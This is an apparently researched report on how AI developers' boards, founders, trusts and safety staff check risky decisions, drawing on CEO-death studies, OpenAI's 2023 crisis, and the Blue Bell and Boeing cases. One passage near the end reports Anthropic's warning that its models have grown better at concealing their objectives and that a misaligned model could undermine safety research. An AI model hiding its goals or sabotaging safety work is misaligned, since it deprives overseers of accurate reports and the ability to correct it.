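The delay may do little for the world as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. By that estimate, each week Anthropic waits postpones them by half a day or less, presumably in part because other developers keep training. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer, which the estimate does not measure.

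Amodei's announcement is an example of a leader using protected authority for caution. A hired chief executive who slowed down less than two weeks after raising about $100 billion might have feared an investor revolt. Amodei had no such reason for fear, though the board could still remove him. Trustees whose job is to protect a safety mission were unlikely to want him removed for being careful. The episode therefore supports protecting leaders from shareholders, but it is much weaker support for SpaceX's approach of protecting its leader from everyone.

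### Whether Anthropic's insiders check one another

Anthropic's structure divides power more than SpaceX's and Meta's do. An impulsive founder has to persuade three others before using the founders' special share, and even all seven founders together cannot elect a majority of the board. The trust's power also does not expire. If founders' judgments vary as widely as research on powerful chief executives suggests, requiring four of them to agree should prevent some of the worst decisions.

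But the founders have worked together for years and started a company around shared beliefs, so they probably make similar mistakes. Dario and Daniela Amodei need only two of the other five to form a majority. If each of those five were equally likely to vote either way, the siblings would get their way 81% of the time. The founders' vote also covers only matters that come before shareholders, so it doesn't require Dario Amodei to consult the other founders before he releases a model.

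*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that the trust has the hard task of acting against people with enormous financial incentives, and that its founding documents could leave it weak even if nobody intended that. The documents are now public and do give the trust real powers, which answers the most extreme version of this worry, but the trust's use of those powers is less reassuring. Narasimhan's appointment in April gave the directors it elects a majority, but they lost it within weeks when Kreps left, and the trust had not restored it by early October.

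Employees could side with either the founders or the trustees in a dispute. They work for the founders, and many own shares whose value depends on the company's growth, so they may back management. But they also include the safety researchers who know most about the models. If the founders tried to overrule the trust after it blocked a dangerous release, those researchers would be well placed to explain to their colleagues why the trustees were right.

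Vonk argues that Anthropic has deliberately disabled shareholder oversight, leaving governments as the remaining outside check. This would still be true after the founders leave, when ordinary shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would elect the other four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Because the trustees would still choose one another, outsiders would have no regular way to replace one who judged badly.

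## Can a board act against someone the company depends on?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back less than five days later. They still had the legal power to remove him, but nearly all of the company's employees had threatened to leave too, and the directors could not run OpenAI without them.

Before acting against someone the company depends on, a board needs to know how much the company would lose if that person left. Ordinary departures are a poor guide, because boards tend to dismiss chief executives when a company is already in trouble, and chief executives may leave when they see trouble coming. Economists have therefore mostly studied what happens when chief executives die or fall ill.

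### When a chief executive dies suddenly

Researchers measure investors' reaction to a death by the abnormal return, which is the change in the share price minus the change expected from the wider market's movement. If a company's shares fall 3% on a day when the expected fall is 1%, the abnormal return is −2%.

Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985), in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, examined 53 deaths. The average stock price reaction was close to zero, but individual reactions varied more than price changes on ordinary days. The reactions were related to whether the executive had founded the company and to measures of the executive's ability and responsibilities.

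Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, repeated the exercise with far more data. They found 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. In 152 cases the death was sudden, such as a car accident, so investors had no illness to warn them. Share prices fell by an average of 1% over the four days around these sudden deaths, which could have been chance. But in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. The averages for different groups show part of the pattern:

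| Sudden deaths | Average abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Companies listed in the last six years | −4.0% |
| Companies listed for longer | +0.7% |

Shares were especially likely to rise after a chief executive's death when the executive was both old and long-serving. Such a rise evidently means investors expect the company to be worth more under the successor, despite the disruption of an abrupt handover. The directors could have replaced the chief executive earlier but had not. Either they overestimated how much the company needed its leader, or they knew better but could not bring themselves to act.

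The reaction could have other explanations. The successor might be paid less, but Jenter and colleagues found that changes in pay explained little of it. Investors might also hope that a founder's heirs will sell the company, though takeovers did not become more common on average. Each third of the sample has only about 50 deaths, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, Jenter and colleagues cite a study by Graham, Kim and Leary of 149 sudden deaths, which similarly found that share prices did better when the chief executive who died was powerful, meaning long-serving, a founder or also the chair.

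Investors seem to have judged these leaders fairly well. Over the next three years, the companies whose shares had reacted worst failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while those whose shares had reacted best failed 5.7 points less often. Profits also moved further in both directions than at comparison companies, but the average hardly changed. This may explain why an earlier study of 109 deaths, by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, found no unusual changes in performance. Gains at some companies can offset losses at others, so the average can stay flat even when chief executives matter.

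The people who run the leading AI developers are all under 59, and SpaceX and Anthropic listed only this year. Both facts suggest that investors would react badly to losing these leaders. But these companies are also among the largest in the world, and the average reaction at large companies was slightly positive. All the characteristics together explain only a small part of the variation in investors' reactions, so nobody can use them to estimate what Anthropic would lose without Dario Amodei.

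### When a chief executive is ill

A hospital stay, unlike a death, takes a chief executive away without changing who runs the company. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day stay by the chief executive lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely.

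People who spend ten days in hospital usually miss much more than ten days of work. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who did not go to hospital. So the estimate covers roughly a month or two of absence, as well as any lack of energy after the patient returned.

Bad company results might cause illness, so Bennedsen and colleagues looked separately at conditions that doctors don't attribute to stress, and at the deadliest diseases, for which people are unlikely to postpone treatment until a quiet period. They found similar effects. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers were in hospital.

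The harm was greatest at fast-growing companies, in industries with highly educated staff, and where power was concentrated, as in family companies and those without a board. Frontier AI developers have the first two traits, and some have the third. But these Danish companies were small or medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), where Bennedsen teaches. A company with thousands of employees presumably has more people who can fill in.

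### Founders and star researchers

Young companies suffer much more from losing a founder. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), by the economists Becker and Hvide, examines nearly 1,500 deaths among the founders of Norwegian companies. The data cover 73,000 companies founded between 1999 and 2015, and a founder is anyone who owned at least 10% at the start, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Small startups often closed after the death, while larger ones tended to survive but grew less, with sales about 60% lower on average. The deaths of non-founder managers did less damage, so the disruption of changing managers cannot be the whole explanation.

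An American study by Choi and colleagues, *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* (NBER, 2021), found smaller but still severe losses. It compared 25,000 startups where a founder or early employee had died with 25,000 similar startups that had no such death. After a death, revenue was 31% lower and employment 15% lower, and some of the harm lasted at least ten years. Losing a founder was much worse than losing an early employee. The effect on employment was twice as large where the founding team had five or fewer members.

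xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with larger teams than that, and they are now much bigger than anything most people would call a startup. If the importance of founders fades as a company grows, as these studies and the results for listed companies together suggest, then directors may go on deferring to a founder for years after the company could manage without one.

AI developers also depend on researchers. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It compared their co-authors at American medical schools, an average of 47 per scientist, with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. For a group of 47, that is roughly the output of two to four average co-authors, in addition to the loss of the scientist's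 own work.

The fall was steepest for co-authors who worked on closely related topics. It was no steeper for those whose star had good connections to research funders. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the group had lost a source of ideas rather than a patron. A safety team that loses its leading researcher may therefore become less productive even if its budget and other members stay the same.

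A dismissed chief executive can start a rival company and hire former colleagues, which none of these people could do, so the studies may understate what a board risks by firing someone. However, a board can choose when to dismiss someone and have a successor ready, which it can't do when it loses someone in a car accident.

### Why loyal directors give way

In Hamdani and Kastiel's account, superstar CEOs have power over even independent directors because of a shared belief, which need not be true, that these CEOs are uniquely valuable. Directors who hold this belief expect the company to lose value if the CEO leaves, and perhaps also if the CEO stays but feels slighted. They may also doubt their own judgment because the CEO's record seems better than theirs. So even when the CEO has not threatened to resign, they approve deals or overlook misconduct that they would not accept from anyone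 else.

Shareholders often give way for the same reason. Between 2013 and 2020, Netflix's shareholders gave majority support to 25 proposals to change how the company was governed, and Netflix ignored the results. Reed Hastings, then its chief executive and now an Anthropic director, owned less than 2% of the shares, so investors could easily have outvoted him, but they kept re-electing him. The board agreed to changes in early 2022, after the share price fell sharply.

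Even regulators may hesitate to remove someone a company depends on. In 2018 Elon Musk settled with the SEC over his claim on Twitter that he had the money to take Tesla private. He had to step down as Tesla's chair but could remain chief executive. Some experts thought the SEC had let him stay because removing him would have hurt the shareholders it was trying to protect.

This power weakens as investors lose faith in the chief executive, and it protects the executive only up to a certain amount of harm. In Hamdani and Kastiel's example, if investors think that a chief executive accounts for 5% of the company's value, directors will tolerate anything expected to cost less than that. Papa John's, an American pizza chain, shows both limits. Its founder, John Schnatter, owned almost 30% of the shares and appeared in its advertisements. His remarks about protests in American football, and others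 he made on a conference call, damaged the brand. He resigned as chair, and the shares closed 11% higher that day. The directors then adopted a defence to stop him from taking over the company.

For safety decisions, the second limit is very loose. Suppose an AI developer is worth $400 billion and investors attribute 6% of that, or $24 billion, to its chief executive, roughly what the share reactions to young founders' deaths would imply. The chief executive wants to release a model that might cause an accident with $500 billion of damage, of which the company would have to bear $100 billion. Directors who think only of shareholders, and who are certain that the chief executive would quit over a delay, will compare these costs:

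*cost of insisting on a delay = $24 billion*

*cost of giving way = chance of an accident × $100 billion*

The directors will give way unless the chance of an accident is above 24%. If they counted all the damage, they would refuse at anything above 4.8% (24 ÷ 500). Both thresholds depend heavily on how likely they think a resignation is. If they put it at one in ten, the cost of insisting falls to $2.4 billion and the first threshold to 2.4%. A chief executive therefore gains a lot by seeming ready to leave, which makes it valuable for directors to find out whether the chief executive really would.

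The theory leaves out chief executives who hold most of the votes, since they don't need anyone to believe the company depends on them. But founders can use that belief to gain votes. Hamdani and Kastiel suggest that founders demand shares with extra votes when their company lists because investors then think it needs them, and that the shares protect them after investors change their minds. Musk at SpaceX and the seven founders of Anthropic obtained such protection before listing this year.

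### Tornetta v. Musk

Delaware's courts have had to decide whether dependence on a chief executive counts as control. The answer matters because judges normally defer to independent directors, but examine a deal with a controlling shareholder much more strictly and can require the controller to prove that it was fair. In 2018 a judge let a lawsuit proceed over Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar company in which Musk was a major shareholder. The judge reasoned that Musk might control Tesla with about 22% of the votes, partly because of his "singularly important role in sustaining Tesla in hard times". Musk later won the case.

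*Tornetta v. Musk* concerned the pay package that Tesla gave Musk the same year. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, argued that the directors had not really negotiated with Musk. After a trial, the judge, Kathaleen McCormick, agreed in January 2024. She held that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of the deal and described him as a prime example of a superstar CEO. According to O'Connell (2025) in *Current Month (December 2025)*, McCormick found that Musk had failed to show that the package, worth around $56 billion, was entirely fair, and she cancelled it.

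She reasoned in part that the directors had never asked whether Tesla needed the package to keep him. Musk had not threatened to leave, and he already owned 21.9% of the company, so each $50 billion rise in its value made him almost $11 billion richer.

Musk made a threat of that kind weeks before the ruling, when he wrote on X that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. In late 2025 Tesla's chair warned shareholders that Musk might leave if they rejected a new pay package worth up to about $1 trillion, and they approved it. The warning may have been accurate, but a board that could not refuse Musk would have given the same warning.

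The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation of Musk's pay package on December 19, 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), the justices chose the narrowest of three ways to resolve the appeal. They held that cancellation was the wrong remedy because it would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and they did not decide whether the package was fair. Bell, Kristy and Grasso note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* that Tornetta received $1 in damages. The court also cut his lawyers' fees.

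O'Connell quotes the justices as saying they had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had done anything wrong. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package* adds that they did not address whether he was a controlling shareholder. The court therefore neither approved nor rejected McCormick's view of superstar CEOs. That view may not matter much in future cases, because Delaware changed its law in March 2025. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes generally no longer counts as a controller, however much the company depends on them.

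The case offers little help to a board that wants to delay a model's release. Courts apply this strict review to deals between a company and its leader, and a release date is not one. The courts also took seven years to settle a dispute over a pay package, while OpenAI's directors had a few days to act.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI was still a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its board had six members. Altman worked there full time, as did Greg Brockman, the president and chair, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to remove Altman.

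| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 17 | The board dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati, the technology chief, interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chair and resigns |
| November 18 | Executives and investors press for Altman's return |
| November 19 | Talks fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman a new research group |
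| November 20 | More than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigns and reinstates the two men |
| November 21 | The board agrees to Altman's return. D'Angelo stays, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replace the other directors |

The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. An executive told staff the next day that the decision was not a response to wrongdoing or to any problem with safety, finances or security. Employees had to guess why the board had fired a successful chief executive.

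Some directors gave examples later. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI regarded the launch as a minor preview based on a model it already offered. The claim about safety processes is more serious, because part-time directors can hardly check those processes themselves.

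In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its evidence came from Murati. He did not show it to Altman because he feared Altman would make the problem disappear.

Microsoft made the employees' letter a stronger threat. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, so signing it carried little risk. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so it could have continued much of the work. The directors therefore faced losing the whole company to its largest investor, not just losing its chief executive.

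Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Many employees probably also admired him or thought the board had behaved badly, and some may have signed the letter because everyone around them had. The letter can't show how much each motive mattered.

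WilmerHale, a law firm, then reviewed the episode for the new board. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had removed him because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published.

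That finding contradicts Toner less than it might seem to. Directors who stop believing their chief executive can no longer rely on what he tells them about safety, even if no particular product worries them. But the finding does mean that the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous release, because the directors were trying to replace the person who supplied their information.

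### Dependence or poor preparation?

The directors made mistakes that a better-prepared board would have avoided. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and attributed the rushed process to the board's inexperience.

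The directors also had no reliable successor. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but soon joined the effort to bring him back. Shear reportedly said that he would resign unless the board showed him its reasons. On the third day Sutskever, one of the four directors who had supported the dismissal, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the decision, while the board was still asking employees to trust it.

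Better preparation might have changed the outcome. If the directors had published two or three documented examples on the first day, some employees would probably have waited to hear more. If the directors had spoken to Microsoft beforehand, it might not have offered jobs to every employee. The directors could also have delayed the dismissal until after the share sale, when employees would have had less to lose.

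But the company's dependence on Altman caused some of the mistakes. If a board consults investors and senior staff before a dismissal, one of them may tell the chief executive, who can then organise support. The directors feared this and kept their plan secret, so nobody was ready to defend their decision. A board dealing with a less popular chief executive could have consulted more people and taken several weeks.

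The episode is good evidence that a chief executive with no controlling stake can defeat a board that has every formal power, but weaker evidence that no board could have removed Altman. It did not test whether a board could delay one model, which might have been much easier because few employees would leave a company over six weeks of extra testing.

### When safety staff leave

Safety researchers have a little of the power that a superstar CEO has. A developer needs people who can find dangerous behaviour in its models, and few people can. However, investors rarely think this year's revenue depends on these researchers. Researchers also tend to leave one at a time, after losing an argument, so their departures give executives little reason to reconsider.

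At OpenAI, Sutskever and Jan Leike led a team called Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

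More departures followed. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term risks had left. In October Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for more powerful AI, left, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

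The effect on safety is harder to judge. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. That would be a serious decline, but stronger competition could have caused it even if everyone had stayed. OpenAI also continued to publish useful safety research, including work on detecting misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The departures seem to have reduced the number of people at OpenAI willing to argue for slower work more than they reduced its ability to do safety research.

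Their knowledge wasn't lost either, unlike that of the scientists whose deaths *Superstar Extinction* studied. Leike also joined Anthropic and continued similar research there. If Anthropic gave him more computing power and listened to him more than OpenAI had, safety research as a whole may have gained from his move even though OpenAI lost. But OpenAI still decides when to release its own models, and a researcher at Anthropic can't delay them.

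xAI has lost an even larger share of its founders. Half of the 12 people who started it in 2023 had left by February 2026. Few of them worked mainly on safety, so the timing of some less prominent departures is more revealing. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before users began making sexual images of real people with Grok on a large scale. According to the same report, Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on the model.

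Losing three people from a small team probably left gaps. But if Musk's dislike of restrictions both drove them away and weakened the safeguards, keeping them would have achieved little. In February a former employee told *The Verge* that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. People who leave unhappily may exaggerate, but this account fits the previous month's events.

Resignations can also inform outsiders. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 with a warning that AI developers are "gambling with our lives". A colleague publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The warning drew wide attention just before the company's listing. But a researcher can resign only once, and then no longer sees the test results.

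In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees reversed a decision in a day or two by threatening to leave together. When about half of the company's long-term safety staff left over several months, their departures did not bring back the team that the company had dissolved. Safety researchers would have more influence if they acted together before a decision was made, but 30 people cannot put as much pressure on a company as 700 can, and the company would lose much less if a rival hired them.

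### What SpaceX and Anthropic tell investors

In its prospectus, SpaceX calls Musk the "driving force" behind its growth, innovation and success. It also describes itself as "highly dependent" on his continued service, according to Moneywise. Washington Technology reports that SpaceX has no key-person insurance, which would pay the company if Musk died. This matters little in practice, because no insurer could replace much of what investors think Musk is worth, and such a policy would not normally pay if he chose to spend his time elsewhere.

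Lawyers include warnings about key people in most prospectuses, so the wording alone is weak evidence of unusual dependence. SpaceX's other commitments are better evidence. The company has promised not to remove its chief executive and has asked for no minimum hours in return, as though it were the more dependent party.

Anthropic's prospectus also lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk to the business, one of five that Nolan (2026) singles out in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A leader who is closely identified with a company can damage it without leaving, as Schnatter did at Papa John's. Amodei's reputation rests partly on his warnings about AI, so a release that seemed reckless could hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a rival that had never promised to be careful. That gives Anthropic's directors a commercial reason to object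 to such a release.

The prospectus also describes a newer dependence on Anthropic's own models, which write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The company warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work, and that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. As models take over more of the research, a safety researcher's resignation will delay less of it, but it will also remove someone who might have noticed that a model had done the work badly.

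## Does better oversight make companies safer, or only more profitable?

A board can serve its shareholders well and still accept risks that fall on other people. Suppose a chemical company could spend $30 million on equipment that removes a 1% chance of a leak. The leak would cause $10 billion of damage, of which the company would pay only $1 billion. On average the equipment prevents $100 million of damage (1% × $10 billion) but saves the company only $10 million, so a diligent board that thinks only of shareholders will turn it down.

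This board would rate well in studies of profit and company value, but few studies measure harm to people outside the company. The closest evidence comes from banks, product recalls and two lawsuits over deaths that the companies' products caused.

### Banks in the financial crisis

Like AI accidents, bank failures are rare and very damaging, and part of the loss falls on outsiders such as depositors, borrowers and taxpayers.

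Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how strong and independent risk managers were at American banking groups. An early version of their study covered the 74 largest listed groups. A group scored higher on their index if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, earned a salary closer to the chief executive's, and worked with a board risk committee that met often. Groups with high scores in 2006 had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk (the size of the losses on a share's worst days) during the financial crisis that followed. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

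The order of events makes it unlikely that the crisis losses shaped the scores. But a cautious bank may both lend carefully and hire a powerful risk officer, so the bank's general caution could explain results that seem to be due to the officer. Tail risk measures shareholders' losses, and a bank's share price will understate the danger to taxpayers if investors expect the government to rescue it. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that internal checks can prevent rare disasters as well as raise profit.

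The findings on busy directors at banks conflict. Elyasiani and Zhang (2015), in *Bank holding company performance, risk, and "busy" board of directors*, found that banking groups whose directors held more outside seats performed better and had less of all five kinds of risk examined, including default risk. Their working paper covered 2001 to 2010, including the financial crisis. They tried to correct for selection with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how busy a board is but should not otherwise affect the bank. The correction works only if that assumption holds, which nobody can fully check. Other research has linked multiple board seats at banks to more risk.

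Kress argues in *Board to Death* that the directors of America's largest financial institutions are too busy to oversee them. Many have full-time executive jobs, and most sit on at least one other board. Kress accepts that directors also learn useful things from these commitments. The directors' workload is clearly heavy, but Elyasiani and Zhang's results are a reason to doubt that it made banks riskier on average.

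The two sets of results can both be right, because a risk officer and an outside director do different work. The officer works at the bank every day and can object to a loan before the bank makes it, while a director hears about the loan weeks later, if at all. The nearest equivalents at AI developers are people such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The bank evidence suggests that their rank and independence may matter more than how many boards the directors sit on. The comparison is imperfect, since a bank's risk officer has decades of data on bad loans and a regulator that expects the bank to have a risk officer.

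### Share options and product recalls

Boards often pay chief executives in share options because they fear that executives avoid worthwhile risks. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so the holder gains if the price rises and loses nothing more if it collapses. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and the chief executive holds options to buy at that price. A carefully tested product would lift the shares to $110. Rushing the product gives an even chance of $150 or $40:

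| | Careful launch | Rushed launch |
|---|---|---|
| Average share price | $110 | $95 |
| Average gain on each option | $10 | $25 |

Shareholders do better with the careful launch, but the chief executive does better with the rushed one.

*Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) tested whether paying chief executives in stock options makes products less safe. According to Public Citizen, the study covered companies in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, and calculated what share of each chief executive's pay came from options over two years. Where the share was larger, companies were more likely to recall products, and recalled more of them. NC State University reports that the link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer.

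Recalls are a flawed measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product at the first doubt while a careless one keeps selling it for years. Companies that pay heavily in options may also launch more new products and therefore have more recalls. But recalls at least concern danger to customers, which Tobin's Q doesn't measure. The result also shows how a board that follows ordinary advice to align pay with the share price could end up with a less cautious company.

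The weaker link for founders is mildly reassuring, since founders run several AI developers. But it shows only that options change founders' behaviour less, not that founders are more careful to begin with.

### Blue Bell's listeria outbreak

In early 2015, the bacterium listeria spread from the factories of Blue Bell Creameries, a large American ice cream maker, into its products, and three people died. The company recalled them all, temporarily closed every plant and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder sued the directors on the company's behalf.

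Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, set out the facts for the Delaware Supreme Court. They come from the shareholder's complaint and the board's own minutes, and at that stage of a case judges must draw fair inferences in favour of the person suing. On that basis, managers and directors had very different information:

| Date | What managers knew | What the board heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | Inspectors repeatedly found problems such as condensation dripping into cartons. Five tests for listeria were positive in 2013 | Nothing about food safety, according to the complaint |
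| January 2014 | An outside laboratory twice reported likely listeria at the Oklahoma plant | Nothing about it at the meeting on January 29 |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three counts of other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and a good report from an environmental regulator |
| September 2014 | Positive listeria tests continued to build up, reaching ten for the year | A sanitation audit "went well" |
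| February 13–21, 2015 | Texas officials and the company's own swabs found listeria | Nothing about it at the meeting on February 19 |
| February 23–25, 2015 | Blue Bell began a limited recall on the 23rd | A first, short report on the recall on the 25th |

The directors then left the response to management and did not hold more frequent emergency meetings. On March 25, two days after a second recall, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and his staff. Blue Bell recalled all its products on April 20.

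The directors met often in 2014, but the company had no food safety committee, no regular agenda item on the subject and no rule requiring managers to send the board test results, so better attendance would not have helped. Kruse, who was responsible for the plants, also chaired the board from 2014 and so had a large say in what the directors discussed. One director, W.J. Rankin, had spent his career working for the Kruse family, who had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after Rankin. The court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue Kruse.

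An AI developer's board could end up in the same position if executives reported only favourable results. A director who heard that an outside evaluation "went well" would have no reason to ask about the ten internal tests that did not.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX tended to push the plane's nose up, so the company added software that pushed it down again. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor, and Boeing told pilots and regulators too little about it. On October 29, 2018, the software forced down a Lion Air flight near Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

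*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), an early-stage ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery, concerned shareholders' claims about what the directors did before the first crash and in the four months between it and the second. Before the first crash, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the full board did not regularly discuss it. Employees' safety complaints reached managers but not directors. According to JD Supra, the shareholders alleged that the board had focused instead on rapid production.

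After the first crash, the directors knew there was a problem. In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software. The directors held an optional call about the crash on November 23, nearly four weeks after it happened. In February 2019 they decided to delay an internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. The second crash came in March, and in April the board formed a committee to examine how Boeing designed and built its aircraft.

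The planes kept flying while Boeing's directors waited for regulators. Waiting might have seemed sensible, because the regulators had access to the wreckage and the directors were not aviation engineers. But the directors could have asked how confident the company's engineers were that the software was safe, and whether to ground the fleet until they knew. An AI developer's directors would face a similar choice if a model that customers were already using caused a serious incident for reasons that were still unclear.

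The crashes also hurt Boeing's shareholders, costing the company about $22.5 billion by 2020 according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Both boards therefore failed shareholders as well as the public, and even a board that cared only about money had ample reason to monitor safety. The two cases are less informative about harms like the chemical leak, where the company would pay only a small part of the cost.

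### What the duty to monitor requires

Delaware's courts have recognised a duty to monitor since a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Directors breach it if they make no genuine attempt to set up a system that reports important problems to them, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Blue Bell's case concerned the first kind of failure. In Boeing's case, according to The D&O Diary (2021), the shareholders made a sufficient case for both, alleging that the board had set up no way to oversee safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs after it.

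The trial court dismissed the Blue Bell case because, in its view, the company had safety controls and the shareholder was really complaining that they had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because those controls belonged to management rather than the board. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor "mission critical" risks at board level, and that following the regulator's rules is not a substitute. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) adds that a board may breach this duty if it leaves compliance entirely to managers.

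This is a low standard, because directors only have to try. A board that set aside an hour each quarter for safety, required managers to send it test results and followed up on bad ones would probably satisfy it, even if its directors understood little of what they read. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's policy of sending risk reports to its board both go well beyond what Blue Bell had.

Shareholders seldom win such cases. Jones Day quotes courts calling the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Written records can decide whether a case survives early dismissal. Weil (2021) reports that the judge in the Boeing case was willing to infer that the board had not overseen safety if the company's documents did not show it doing so. That gives directors a reason to put safety on the agenda, but also to produce minutes that make a short discussion look thorough.

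The financial consequences for directors are small. The judge let the claims against Boeing's directors go ahead and dismissed those against its officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The case then settled for $237.5 million, about 1% of Boeing's estimated costs. The directors' insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing, since the shareholders had sued on its behalf. Victims' families had to bring their own claims.

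The duty could be weaker still for AI developers because they face less safety regulation. Ice cream makers and aircraft manufacturers must follow detailed safety laws, so a board that ignores safety is usually also ignoring the law. Courts are more reluctant to act when directors merely misjudge a lawful risk. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors should have responded to warnings about risky mortgages. Newer laws, such as California's requirement to publish a safety framework, give AI developers' boards some legal obligations to monitor, but these cover much less than the FDA's rules for a food factory. Delaware's decisions also do not bind the courts that would judge SpaceX's directors, because SpaceX is a Texas company. Finally, shareholders sue over losses that have already happened, so a lawsuit could not stop a dangerous release in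 time.

### Why AI developers cannot yet be compared

With only five companies to compare, it is close to impossible to check whether AI developers with better oversight have better safety records.

SpaceX and Meta are each controlled by one person, and nobody has that much power at the other three developers. Suppose these two had the worst safety records. There are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so chance alone would produce this result one time in ten. Even a perfect match with the theory would therefore miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. A researcher could also pick a different feature after seeing the safety records, such as whether the chief executive runs another company. If ten features were unrelated to safety and to each other, and each split the companies into groups of two and three, the chance that at least one would match the safety records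 perfectly would be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

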